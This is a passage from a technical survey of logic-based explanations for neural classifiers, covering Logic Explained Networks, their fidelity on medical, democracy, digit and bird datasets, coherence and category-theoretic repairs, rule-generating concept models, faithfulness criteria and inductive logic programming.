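The network multiplies each concept's score by its importance α̃, and the formula includes only concepts whose importance is at least 0.5. A higher temperature τ raises the importance of concepts with smaller weight sums, so the formula may include more of them. Suppose three concepts have weight sums of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.6. With τ = 0.7, their importances are 1, 0.75 and 0.14, so the formula includes the first two. With τ = 5, they are 1, 0.96 and 0.76, so it includes all three.

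Training adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for spreading importance over many concepts:

$$\lambda\sum_i H(\alpha^i),\qquad H(\alpha)=-\sum_j\alpha_j\ln\alpha_j$$

The index *i* runs over the classes. The entropy *H* is zero when one concept has all the importance and highest when all concepts are equally important.

Barbiero and colleagues compared the entropy penalty with an L1 penalty on artificial data, where one class is the XOR of the features x₁ and x₂. With the L1 penalty, x₃ had an importance of about 0.99 for that class even though the class doesn't depend on it. With the entropy penalty, the importance of irrelevant features fell to nearly zero.

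A concept can still influence the network after it drops out of the formula. In the example with τ = 0.7, the third concept isn't in the formula, but 14% of its score still reaches the network.

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) released software for several of these networks in *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks*. Their demonstration program trains an entropy-based network on XOR and extracts the formula in about 40 lines.

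### Results on patients, democracies, digits and birds

The two papers tested LENs on four datasets:

- MIMIC-II contains records of intensive-care patients. The network predicts from 90 features whether a patient will be alive after 28 days.
- V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) rates 202 countries since 1789. One LEN predicts 82 indices from 483 detailed indicators, and another uses the indices to predict whether a country is an electoral democracy.
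- MNIST contains images of handwritten digits. A detector identifies the digit, and the LEN decides whether it is even or odd.
- CUB is the collection of bird photographs described earlier. A detector predicts 108 attributes, and the LEN predicts one of 200 species.

The table compares the LENs with decision trees and Bayesian rule lists. Length is the average number of terms in a formula after conversion to disjunctive normal form. The other figures are percentages. Consistency measures how often the same concepts reappear in the formulas when the method is retrained on different parts of the data.

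| Measure and dataset | Tree | Rule list | ψ | ReLU | μ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy, MIMIC-II | 77.5 | 76.4 | 77.2 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 79.1 |
| Classifier accuracy, V-Dem | 85.6 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 94.5 |
| Classifier accuracy, MNIST | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Classifier accuracy, CUB | 81.6 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Fidelity, MIMIC-II | 100 | 100 | 51.6 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 79.1 |
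| Fidelity, V-Dem | 100 | 100 | 69.7 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 90.9 |
| Fidelity, MNIST | 100 | 100 | 65.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Fidelity, CUB | 100 | 100 | 77.3 | 89.3 | 95.2 | 99.9 |
| Length, MIMIC-II | 66.6 | 57.7 | 20.6 | 39.5 | 15.8 | 3.5 |
| Length, V-Dem | 30.2 | 145.7 | 5.4 | 18.4 | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| Length, MNIST | 47.5 | 1,352.3 | 96.9 | 73.3 | 80.5 | 50.0 |
| Length, CUB | 45.9 | 8.9 | 16.0 | 60.6 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
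| Consistency, MIMIC-II | 40.5 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 71.4 | 28.8 |
| Consistency, V-Dem | 72.0 | 73.3 | 38.0 | 64.6 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Consistency, MNIST | 41.7 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Consistency, CUB | 21.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 35.5 |

In these 2021 results, the ReLU, μ and entropy-based networks usually classified better than the trees and rule lists. The entropy-based network was about as accurate as an ordinary neural network, which scored 77.8% on MIMIC-II, 94.5% on V-Dem and 93.1% on CUB. The entropy-based network's formulas were very short except on MNIST.

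The LENs' weakness is fidelity. In their review of earlier work, Ciravegna and colleagues write that explanations from a network of this kind "will perfectly match the classifier predictions", but in their own results the match ranges from 51.6%, for the ψ network on the intensive-care dataset MIMIC-II, to 99.9%. Every variant had its lowest fidelity on MIMIC-II, the only one of the four tasks where the concepts don't largely determine the answer. Whether a digit is even follows from which digit it is, and on CUB the voted attribute labels nearly identify the species. V-Dem calculates its electoral democracy index from five of the 82 indices, and one of the μ network's formulas included four of these: freedom of expression, freedom of association, clean elections and elected officials.

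The comparison of lengths favours LENs because converting a rule list to disjunctive normal form writes out the unstated conditions behind each ELSE, so a list with a few short lines can become a formula with hundreds of terms. Barbiero and colleagues also tuned their own network but ran the rule lists with default settings. For the rule lists, they used the original method of Letham and colleagues, which took about three days on CUB, while the entropy-based network took less than three minutes.

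The papers also report the accuracy of the formulas. On MIMIC-II it was 71.8% for the μ network, 70.6% for rule lists, 69.2% for trees and 66.9% for the entropy-based network. These figures aren't comparable with the classifier accuracies in the table, because Barbiero and colleagues score formulas by averaging the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over the classes. This is why the tree's accuracy is 77.5% and its formula's is 69.2%, even though a tree and its formula always give the same answers. Ciravegna and colleagues report the same figures for trees and rule lists, so they presumably used the same score.

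Ciravegna and colleagues trained LENs to copy another classifier on MIMIC-II. The μ network's formulas match those from the ordinary MIMIC-II test to two decimal places in accuracy, length, fidelity and consistency. Networks trained on different labels would be very unlikely to match this closely, so these results are weak evidence about how well LENs explain other classifiers.

### What the formulas look like

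For MIMIC-II, Barbiero and colleagues give this pair of formulas from the entropy-based network:

- recover ↔ ¬liver_disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬cancer
- not_recover ↔ cancer ∨ (high_age ∧ ¬normal_IV_fluids)

Each formula is easy to read, but the two can contradict each other. An old patient with an abnormal amount of intravenous fluid and none of the three diseases satisfies both formulas, while a younger patient with liver disease but no cancer satisfies neither. This can happen because the method extracts each class formula separately and doesn't require exactly one of them to be true.

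The bird formulas are often surprising. The one for the Black-billed Cuckoo doesn't mention its bill:

Black_billed_Cuckoo ↔ grey_legs ∧ brown_crown

This formula only needs to separate the cuckoo from the 199 other species in the collection. A birdwatcher who took it as a description of the cuckoo would misidentify many birds outside the collection.

Ciravegna and colleagues also used the bird formulas to detect adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. If an alteration changes the predicted species, the predicted attributes may no longer match that species, so the classifier can reject images whose predictions violate the formulas. This made the classifier significantly more accurate under attack. The ReLU network's longer formulas gave the best protection, although they are harder to read.

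### Rows missing from the truth table

An empirical truth table contains only the combinations of values that occur in the data, whereas an ordinary one has a row for every possible combination. The 90 features of MIMIC-II have about 10²⁷ possible combinations, but the database has only 32,536 patients. Pruning helps a great deal, since a formula with three concepts needs only eight rows.

The class formula is false for every missing row, regardless of the network's output. If the data for the XOR example had included (0.2, 0.7) but no input that rounds to (1, 0), the formula would have been ¬c₁ ∧ c₂, which is wrong for (0.6, 0.3) even though the network classifies that input correctly.

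The digit experiment illustrates the problem well. Ten digit concepts allow 1,024 combinations, but if the detector makes no mistakes, only ten of them occur, with exactly one digit true in each. The entropy-based network's formula for "even" joins five conjunctions of ten literals, one for each even digit. The μ network's formula is much shorter:

even ↔ ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine

The two formulas agree on all ten ordinary combinations. If an image is so blurred that every digit's score is below 0.5, the μ formula classifies it as even, while the entropy-based network's formulas classify it as neither even nor odd. Test images rarely contain such combinations, so a fidelity of over 99% is little evidence of how the networks handle them.

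Barbiero and colleagues describe their network as the only method whose formulas match the logically correct answer for this task. They write that answer as the exclusive OR of the digits, for example odd ↔ one ⊕ three ⊕ five ⊕ seven ⊕ nine. The exclusive OR and the extracted formula always agree when at most one digit is true, but they can differ when several are. If the detector outputs both a 1 and a 2, the exclusive OR is true and the extracted formula is false.

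When few concepts remain, a program could fill in the missing rows by running the network on each combination of zeros and ones, which would take 1,024 runs for the digits. The formula might still not match the network, because the network may treat a score of 0.6 differently from a score of 1. *NN2Rules* avoids missing rows by decomposing the whole network into rules. The full list of rules has 100% fidelity, but a shorter version that keeps only some of them has less.

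Filling in every row may also be unnecessary. No handwritten digit is both a 2 and a 3, so some people may not care what the formula gives in such cases. But detectors make mistakes, so these impossible combinations can still occur in their output.

### First-order logic with one variable

Ciravegna and colleagues present their formulas as first-order logic. Written in full, the formula for recovering patients is:

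∀c (recover(c) ↔ ¬liver_disease(c) ∧ ¬stroke(c) ∧ ¬cancer(c))

The sentence has only one variable, and every predicate applies to a single object, so checking the sentence means checking the same propositional formula once for each patient. The formulas contain no relations between objects, such as "is in the same ward as", and never combine "for every" with "there is", so they don't use the power that first-order logic adds to propositional logic.

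The quantifier does extend each formula from the training examples to every possible input. Ciravegna and colleagues assume that their formulas generalise this way. Read literally as a claim about the network, a formula that begins with ∀ is false if it has a single exception, so every formula with a fidelity below 100% is false. These formulas are better read as summaries that are usually right.

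### Malware and later methods

Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, tested LENs on a much larger dataset of 800,000 Windows program files, half of them malicious. With the 1,000 most informative features, a LEN was 92.3% accurate, compared with 95% for the most accurate ordinary neural network they tested. With all the features, the LEN was only 87.0% accurate. They suggest this was because converting the data to yes-or-no features created many noisy ones.

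They also found that LENs can choose poor conjunctions for the class formula when ranking each one by its own accuracy. Suppose 500 of 1,000 files are malicious. One conjunction matches 450 malicious files and 200 harmless ones, so used alone it classifies 75% of the files correctly. Another matches 150 malicious files and no harmless ones, which gives 65%. The first conjunction ranks higher, although including it in the formula would cause 200 false alarms.

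Anthony and colleagues instead rank conjunctions by precision, the share of matched files that are actually malicious. They start with a threshold equal to the network's precision, keep the conjunctions that meet it, and then lower and raise the threshold as long as accuracy improves. With up to 30 features, the resulting formulas were more accurate and more faithful than those from the standard method. Including many more conjunctions gave the most accurate formulas, but these were too long to read.

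Other researchers have found similar or larger gaps between LEN-style rules and the networks they explain. *LR-XFL* (2023) extracts rules when several parties train a classifier together without sharing their data. One of its rules predicts that patients will recover if they have had no stroke, have no cancer and are not old. This rule is close to the entropy-based network's rule for MIMIC-II, and its fidelity is similar, at 76.4%.

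*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) uses an entropy-based LEN to explain graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules. In tests by *LogicXGNN* (2025), this method's fidelity was only 52.5% to 62.2% on five datasets. When the rules also had to be grounded in the data, fidelity was at most 39.0%. The LEN may not be the main cause of the low fidelity, because its inputs are concepts learned by another network rather than human labels.

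Newer methods can extract fairly faithful rules from networks that weren't designed for rule extraction. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports a fidelity of 90.3% on a version of XOR, with about 11 rules extracted in 1.2 seconds. A competing method, CGXPLAIN, reached 92.4% with about four rules in 9.1 seconds. These figures can't be compared directly with those for LENs, which come from other datasets.

*LogicCBMs* (2025) builds the logic into the classifier. Its network combines concept scores using fuzzy versions of AND, OR and similar operations, which work on numbers between 0 and 1. The prediction is the result of a logical formula, whereas a LEN can compute its answer in any way and gets a formula only afterwards.

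## When the rule and the network disagree, and two repairs

Formulas from Logic Explained Networks often disagree with the networks they describe. One cause is rounding, because the network computes with scores between 0 and 1, while the formula uses only true and false. Fioravanti and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple function of two inputs:

$$f(x,y)=\min(1,\;x+y)$$

This is one of several ways to extend OR to numbers between 0 and 1. If scores of 0.5 or more count as 1 and lower scores count as 0, two similar inputs give these results:

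| Input | Rounded input | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0) | 0.6 | 1 |

Truth-table extraction turns both rows into ¬x ∧ ¬y, so the same conjunction would explain why one input belongs to the class and why the other doesn't.

### How many inputs are affected

The possible inputs fill a square with sides of length 1. If x or y is at least 0.5, their sum is too, so the function agrees with the formula x ∨ y. If both are below 0.5, the input lies in a smaller square with an area of 1/4. The formula gives 0 everywhere in that small square, but the function gives class 1 in the half where x + y is at least 0.5. The two therefore disagree on one eighth of all inputs:

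$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=\tfrac18$$

No other formula in x and y can do better. Every input in the small square rounds to (0, 0), so a formula must give them all the same answer, which is wrong for half of them. If inputs are spread evenly, even perfect extraction can reach at most 87.5% fidelity.

Different cut-offs sometimes solve the problem. In another example from Fioravanti and colleagues, a classifier outputs 1 when x₁ is below 0.4 and x₂ is above 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the inputs (0.3, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.55) both round to (0, 1), but they belong to different classes. Cut-offs of 0.4 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂ would separate them. Changing the cut-offs doesn't work for min(1, x + y), because the boundary between its classes is diagonal. Dividing each input into ten bands, with a predicate for each, would reduce the error from 12.5% to 2.5%, but the formula would be much longer.

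### Coherent functions

Fioravanti and colleagues call a function coherent if rounding its inputs first never changes its rounded output. If δ is the rounding step, this means that for every input x:

$$\delta(f(x))=\delta(f(\delta(x)))$$

The function min(x, y), which extends AND, is coherent because the smaller of two scores reaches 0.5 exactly when both do. The function max(0, x + y − 1) also extends AND but is not coherent. For the input (0.6, 0.6) it gives 0.2, which rounds to 0, but rounding the inputs first gives (1, 1) and an output of 1.

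When a network is coherent and a program has filled in every row of the truth table, the resulting formula matches the network on every input, not just on zeros and ones.

Joining two coherent functions gives another coherent function. Suppose *f* computes some concepts and *g* computes a class from them. Then:

$$\delta(g(f(x)))=\delta(g(\delta(f(x))))=\delta(g(\delta(f(\delta(x)))))=\delta(g(f(\delta(x))))$$

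The middle equality holds because *f* is coherent, and the other two hold because *g* is.

Fioravanti and colleagues express this in category theory, the mathematics of things that people can join end to end. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and two arrows that meet combine into one. Here the arrows are the coherent functions. A functor translates one category into another and preserves these combinations. The "explaining functor" *F* translates each coherent function into the true-or-false function it computes on rounded inputs, so that:

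$$F(g\circ f)=F(g)\circ F(f)$$

This makes it safe to substitute one formula into another. If one formula defines a concept and another uses that concept to define a species, replacing the concept with its definition in the species formula gives a correct explanation of the whole.

Without coherence, substitution can fail. Let *f*(x) be 0.2 when x is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, and let *g*(x) be 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is above 0. On zeros and ones, after rounding, each function copies its input, so the combined formula is output ↔ input. But *f* never outputs 0, so *g*(*f*(x)) is always 1. The value 0.2 counts as "no" in the formula, but *g* maps it to 1, and concept leakage works the same way.

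### Forcing a network to be coherent

Most networks probably aren't coherent, so Fioravanti and colleagues describe two corrections. Both keep the original output wherever the function is coherent. One adds an input that supplies the output where coherence fails. The other replaces the output there with that of a function known to be coherent, such as one that always gives 1.

The theorems about these corrections are not quite right as stated. Their proofs assume that a function coherent at one input is coherent at every input that rounds to the same values. But min(1, x + y) is coherent at (0.2, 0.2) and not at (0.2, 0.4), although both inputs round to (0, 0). Changing the output to 1 only at inputs like (0.2, 0.4) would leave the two inputs in different classes, so the corrected function would still be incoherent. The corrections do work if, whenever coherence fails at one input, they apply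 to every input that rounds to the same values.

Fioravanti and colleagues also prove that no correction can respect composition for all functions, provided that it leaves coherent functions unchanged. The proof is short:

1. Take an incoherent function *g*. The correction must change its output for some input *a*.
2. Let *f* be the function that always outputs *a*. Constant functions are coherent, so the correction leaves *f* unchanged.
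3. The combined function *g*(*f*(x)) always outputs *g*(*a*). It is also constant, so the correction leaves it unchanged.
4. Correcting *f* and *g* separately and then combining them gives the corrected value of *g* at *a*, which differs from *g*(*a*).

If the correction gives *g* an extra input, the two parts no longer fit together at all.

Fioravanti and colleagues still get a functor with a quotient construction, which groups all functions that have the same correction. Each group contains exactly one coherent function. To combine two groups, they combine the two coherent functions and take the group that contains the result.

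This satisfies the definition of a functor, but its guarantee applies only to the corrected functions. In the substitution example, a correction could make *g* output 0 for all inputs below 0.5. The quotient construction would then give the formula output ↔ input, although the original functions together always output 1. A user could therefore receive formulas that compose correctly but misdescribe the network.

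### The experiment with "nc"

Fioravanti and colleagues tested their approach with Logic Explained Networks on two artificial tasks. The first was to learn XOR of the rounded inputs, which is coherent, and training included an extra term that encouraged coherence. The second was to learn the fuzzy OR function min(1, x + y), without that term. Each network trained on 1,000 points spread evenly over the square. The 1,000 test points lay mostly in difficult areas, near the XOR boundary or around the incoherent region of the fuzzy OR.

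The table gives percentages on the test points. The symbol *nc*, for "non-coherent", is an extra input that marks the points where coherence fails.

| Task | Network accuracy | Coherence | Rule for class 0 | Score | Rule for class 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 95.5 | 94.8 | (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬y) | 94.8 | (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (y ∧ ¬x) | 94.8 |
| Fuzzy OR | 88.4 | 67.1 | ¬y | 67.1 | x ∨ ¬x | 75.7 |
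| Fuzzy OR, repaired | – | – | ¬x ∧ ¬nc | 83.8 | x ∨ nc | 83.8 |

The rule x ∨ ¬x is a tautology, so it is true of every input. Its score of 75.7% is therefore the share of test points in class 1, and the repaired rule, x ∨ nc, is only 8.1 percentage points better than always answering 1. The repaired rule also omits y, so it is false for the input (0.2, 0.7), which belongs to class 1 but lies outside the incoherent region. If nc marks that region correctly, x ∨ y ∨ nc would match the target function on every input.

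Two details make the results harder to interpret. The published paper labels the rule scores "accuracy", but an earlier version, *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025), labelled the same figures "fidelity". The two measures can differ here because the network was wrong on 11.6% of the test points. The published paper also reports a coherence of 98.5% on the evenly spread training points, whereas the exact function would have about 87.5%, so the reported measure may differ from the formal definition.

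A more basic objection is that *nc* marks the failure without explaining it. To set its value, a program has to compare the network's answers before and after rounding the input. Someone who asked why (0.2, 0.4) belongs to class 1 would learn only that the ordinary rule doesn't work there, not the actual reason, which is that two weak pieces of evidence are together enough for class 1. Still, *nc* could be a useful warning not to rely on the rest of the formula for a particular input.

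Both tasks are also synthetic, with two inputs and a known answer. Fioravanti and colleagues leave tests on concept bottlenecks to future work. With 100 concepts, there would be about 10³⁰ groups of inputs that round to the same values, so finding every group in which coherence fails would be far harder.

### A new rule for each input

Another way to prevent disagreement is to let the rule compute the prediction. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) does this with the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which gives each concept a truth score and an embedding, a list of numbers. For each input and class, one small network computes from each concept's embedding whether the concept is relevant. Another computes its role, which is positive if the rule requires the concept and negative if the rule requires its absence. DCR then evaluates the resulting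 rule on the truth scores.

Their example is a banana, with three concepts:

| Concept | Truth score | Relevant | Role | Value in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 1 | no | negative | 1 |
| round | 0 | yes | negative | 1 |
| yellow | 1 | yes | positive | 1 |

An irrelevant concept always gets the value 1, so it can't affect the result. The rule is:

banana ↔ ¬round ∧ yellow

DCR computes NOT as 1 minus the score and AND as the minimum. With truth scores of 0.2 for *round* and 0.7 for *yellow*, the rule "*yellow* AND NOT *round*" scores min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7. These operations are coherent except at exactly 0.5, so a rounded rule almost always gives the same answer as the original. In the examples Barbiero and colleagues report, the two disagreed at most 0.02% of the time.

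DCR also recovered known rules. It was 97.4% accurate at adding two handwritten digits, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that were given the rules of addition. Its formula for a sum of 17 required a 9 and an 8 in either order. On XOR, one of its rules revealed a mislabelled test example, in which two false concepts had the label 1 instead of 0.

DCR improved the AUC by up to about 25% over decision trees and other readable classifiers that used only truth scores. The largest gains came on tasks where the embeddings contain information that the truth scores lack. One such task, Dot, involves two random arrows. Each concept indicates whether an arrow points roughly the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the class indicates whether the two arrows point roughly the same way as each other. Two examples can therefore have identical concept values but belong to different classes.

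To classify both correctly, DCR has to generate different rules for them, which it can do because the networks that generate the rules take the embeddings as input. If *yellow* has a truth score of 1, the rule *yellow* gives 1 and the rule ¬*yellow* gives 0, so the role network can produce either answer from the same concept value. The rule always matches the prediction, but the reason that rule was generated may be in the embedding.

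Joining the rules from all training examples with OR gives a formula for the whole class. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that this formula may not match DCR's reasoning exactly. It also can't distinguish inputs with the same concept values, even when DCR does.

*CLMN* (2025) applies similar role and relevance networks to language models. It warns that a classifier using only the rules would perform badly because it would ignore much of the information in the features. If another component supplies the final answer, the rules again only accompany that answer as an explanation, and their fidelity must be measured.

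### A fixed rulebook

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) presents the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), which learns a rulebook during training. People can read all the possible rules before using the system. Each rule marks every concept as positive, negative or irrelevant. For a new photograph, a detector predicts the concepts, a neural selector chooses a rule, and CMR checks whether the concepts satisfy it.

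Suppose the rulebook for "apple" contains just two rules, *red* and *red* ∧ ¬*square*. With s₁ and s₂ recording which rule the selector chose, the whole procedure is:

apple ↔ (s₁ ∧ red) ∨ (s₂ ∧ red ∧ ¬square)

Exactly one of s₁ and s₂ is true. A solver can prove from this formula that apple → red, whichever rule the selector chooses. The proof covers every possible input, whereas DCR can generate a new rule for an unseen input. Experts can also add a rule to the rulebook or change a concept's role in an existing rule.

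The selector still has a great deal of power. A red, square object satisfies *red* but not *red* ∧ ¬*square*, so the selector alone determines whether CMR calls it an apple. Debot and colleagues prove that in an extreme case the selector can determine every answer. They use a rulebook with three rules:

- True for every input
- True only if all the concepts are true
- True only if all the concepts are false

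To answer "yes", the selector chooses the rule that is always true. To answer "no", it chooses the rule that requires every concept to be true if at least one is false, and the rule that requires every concept to be false if all are true. CMR can therefore be as accurate as an unrestricted neural network whatever its concepts are, but rules chosen this way would not explain its answers.

Debot and colleagues recognise this danger and train the rules to resemble the concept values of the examples they apply to. This works only when the answer is "yes". CMR answers "no" when the example's concepts don't satisfy the chosen rule, so that rule can't describe the example. A user who asks why an object isn't an apple may get a rule that the selector chose because the object doesn't satisfy it.

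Debot and colleagues report that CMR discovered rules matching known ones and balanced accuracy and interpretability better than earlier concept-based systems. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the method so that rules also predict most of the concepts from a few starting ones. A neural network still predicts the starting concepts, and another selects the rule at each step.

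### Logic gates and weighted sums

*LogicCBMs* puts logic gates between the concepts and the classes, so it needs no separate network to choose rules. Each gate receives two concepts, paired at random because learned pairs worked no better. Training gives each gate a weight for each of 16 operations, including AND, OR, XOR and implication, and the gate outputs the largest weighted result. The score for a class is a weighted sum of all the gates' outputs.

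The bird classifier has 250 gates for 200 species. For the Grasshopper Sparrow, one important gate is true when the bird has a grey primary colour or an olive belly, but not both. For the Ringed Kingfisher, another gate is the implication "if the wing is spotted, the upper parts are black", which is also true of every bird without a spotted wing.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of several classifiers on CUB, AwA2 (animals) and CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals).

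| Classifier | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 75.2 | 88.8 | 55.4 |
| Bottleneck with an extra neural layer | 72.6 | 89.2 | 65.0 |
| Logic gates, 16 operations | 81.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |
| Logic gates, 8 simpler operations | 63.3 | 86.4 | 59.5 |

The full set of operations also gave shorter formulas than DCR. For XOR with three inputs, the gates needed 48 parameters and expressed the answer as c₁ ⊕ c₂ ⊕ c₃, while DCR needed 783 parameters and a long list of conjunctions.

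The paper calls each class score a "logic formula", but the score is a sum, like the one behind Park's bar chart of the grosbeak. A complete explanation of one bird species would have up to 250 weighted terms. The individual gates aren't coherent either. The AND gate multiplies its inputs, so two scores of 0.6 give 0.36. Both concepts round to "yes" but the output rounds to "no", so a reader who saw only the rounded concepts could misjudge the output.

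The results also depend on how heavily training penalises concept errors. When the researchers gave these errors ten times as much weight on CUB, species accuracy fell from 81.6% to 47.2%, and at a hundred times the original weight it fell to 41.9%. This suggests that the higher accuracy depends partly on scores that don't match the concepts they are named after. However, the extra weight may also have left the network less well trained to recognise species.

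### Concepts as a remaining source of error

All three systems still rely on a neural network to turn a photograph into concepts. CMR might come with a proof that it never predicts "apple" when *blue* is true, but *blue* here is the detector's output. If the detector misses the colour of a blue ball, CMR can predict "apple" without violating the proved property. Explanations proved by solvers have the same limit when they start from predicted concepts.

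When DCR makes a mistake, a person can use its rule to check whether the mistake came from a wrong concept or from a rule that used an unsuitable set of concepts. Neither check explains why the detector responded to the photograph as it did, or why the rule-writing networks produced one rule rather than another. Comparing inputs with identical concept values but different predictions would at least show how often the choice of rule, rather than the concepts, determines the prediction.

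### Different tests of faithfulness

Whether an explanation counts as faithful also depends on the test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations that give each feature a number or select the most important features. They compared three common criteria:

- **Infidelity** measures how badly the numbers predict changes in the classifier's score.
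- **Sufficiency** measures how much the score falls when only the selected features remain.
- **Comprehensiveness** measures how much the score falls without the selected features.

Low values are better for infidelity and sufficiency, and high values are better for comprehensiveness. In their example, a classifier gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing each feature by itself lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different numbers to the features, and in each, the two features with the highest numbers count as selected.

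| Numbers given to the features | Selected features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one criterion. The one in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its two selected features give a score of only 1 on their own, so it does badly on sufficiency.

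Shanklin and colleagues argue that such criteria test different claims, and that a list of important features leaves unclear which claim is meant. It might mean that the features are enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on them. They recommend choosing a criterion to suit the explanation's purpose.

A logical rule specifies whether a condition is only sufficient for a classifier's answer or also necessary. The formula *A* → *grosbeak* means that *A* is enough for the classifier to answer "grosbeak", while *A* ↔ *grosbeak* also means that the classifier never gives that answer without *A*. Someone still has to choose the inputs for testing the rule, and that choice can change the result. The formula x ∨ y matches min(1, x + y) on 87.5% of inputs when both scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but on only half of those where both scores are below 0.5.

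The choice of criterion matters in American lending, where the law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method from researchers at Wells Fargo that takes the difference between an applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile and divides it among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. The conjunction short_history ∧ high_credit_use would show this interaction, which a list of separate reasons leaves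 out.

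## Explanations with relations and quantifiers

A rule about a grosbeak, a patient or a loan applicant describes a single object. Some classifiers respond to how several objects are arranged, and a rule about them needs relations between objects. "Some circle is left of some square" is one short sentence of first-order logic:

∃x ∃y (circle(x) ∧ square(y) ∧ left_of(x, y))

Propositional logic has no variables, so it needs a separate symbol for every fact about every object. For a picture with five numbered objects, the same claim begins like this:

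(circle_1 ∧ square_2 ∧ left_1_2) ∨ (circle_1 ∧ square_3 ∧ left_1_3) ∨ …

The full formula has 5 × 4 = 20 brackets, one for each ordered pair of objects. A picture with six objects needs a new formula with 30 brackets, while the first-order sentence stays the same. Sentences that mix quantifiers grow much faster. "Every circle is left of some square" is also short:

∀x (circle(x) → ∃y (square(y) ∧ left_of(x, y)))

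In disjunctive normal form, this becomes 5⁵ = 3,125 conjunctions for five objects before any simplification, and 46,656 for six.

Heat maps can't express claims that involve relations or quantifiers. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives the example of a wheel rim that passes inspection because all its blowholes are smaller than 0.5 mm. A heat map could highlight the blowholes, but a viewer might mistake them for a reason to reject the rim.

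For a fixed, finite set of objects, quantifiers only abbreviate a longer propositional formula. Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, argues that most systems combining neural networks with logic are essentially propositional for this reason, whatever notation they use. First-order logic can express more than propositional logic when the objects are unknown or infinitely many. A program can then confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it may run forever if the conclusion doesn't follow. Explanations of pictures avoid this problem because a program can check a sentence against a finite list of objects.

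### How inductive logic programming finds a rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules with variables from positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, which consists of facts and general rules about the examples. The learned rules, together with the background knowledge, should imply every positive example and no negative one.

These six invented pictures each show a row of shapes:

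| Picture | Shapes from left to right | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | circle, square | positive |
| 2 | circle, triangle, square | positive |
| 3 | square, circle, square | positive |
| 4 | square, circle | negative |
| 5 | circle, triangle | negative |
| 6 | triangle, square, circle | negative |

Pictures 1 and 4 contain the same shapes, so no rule that only lists the contents can separate them.

Aleph, a widely used ILP program, starts by picking one positive example. In picture 1, the background knowledge describes two objects with three facts: one is a circle, the other is a square, and the circle is left of the square. Aleph replaces the objects with variables and looks for the best rule that uses some or all of these facts. By default, a rule's score is the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. Three facts allow eight rules:

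| Conditions | Positive | Negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| circle(x) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| left_of(x, y) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| square(y) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| circle(x) ∧ square(y) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| circle(x) ∧ left_of(x, y) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| square(y) ∧ left_of(x, y) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| circle(x) ∧ square(y) ∧ left_of(x, y) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The last rule covers no negative examples, so Aleph keeps it. Aleph then removes the positive examples the rule covers and, if any remain, repeats the search with one of them. Here none remain, so the result is the sentence about circles and squares.

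These rules use quantifiers in a limited way. Each rule applies to every picture, and its conditions require that certain objects exist. Saying that all blowholes on the rim are small also requires negation, as in "the rim has no blowhole that isn't small".

### From LIME patches to rules

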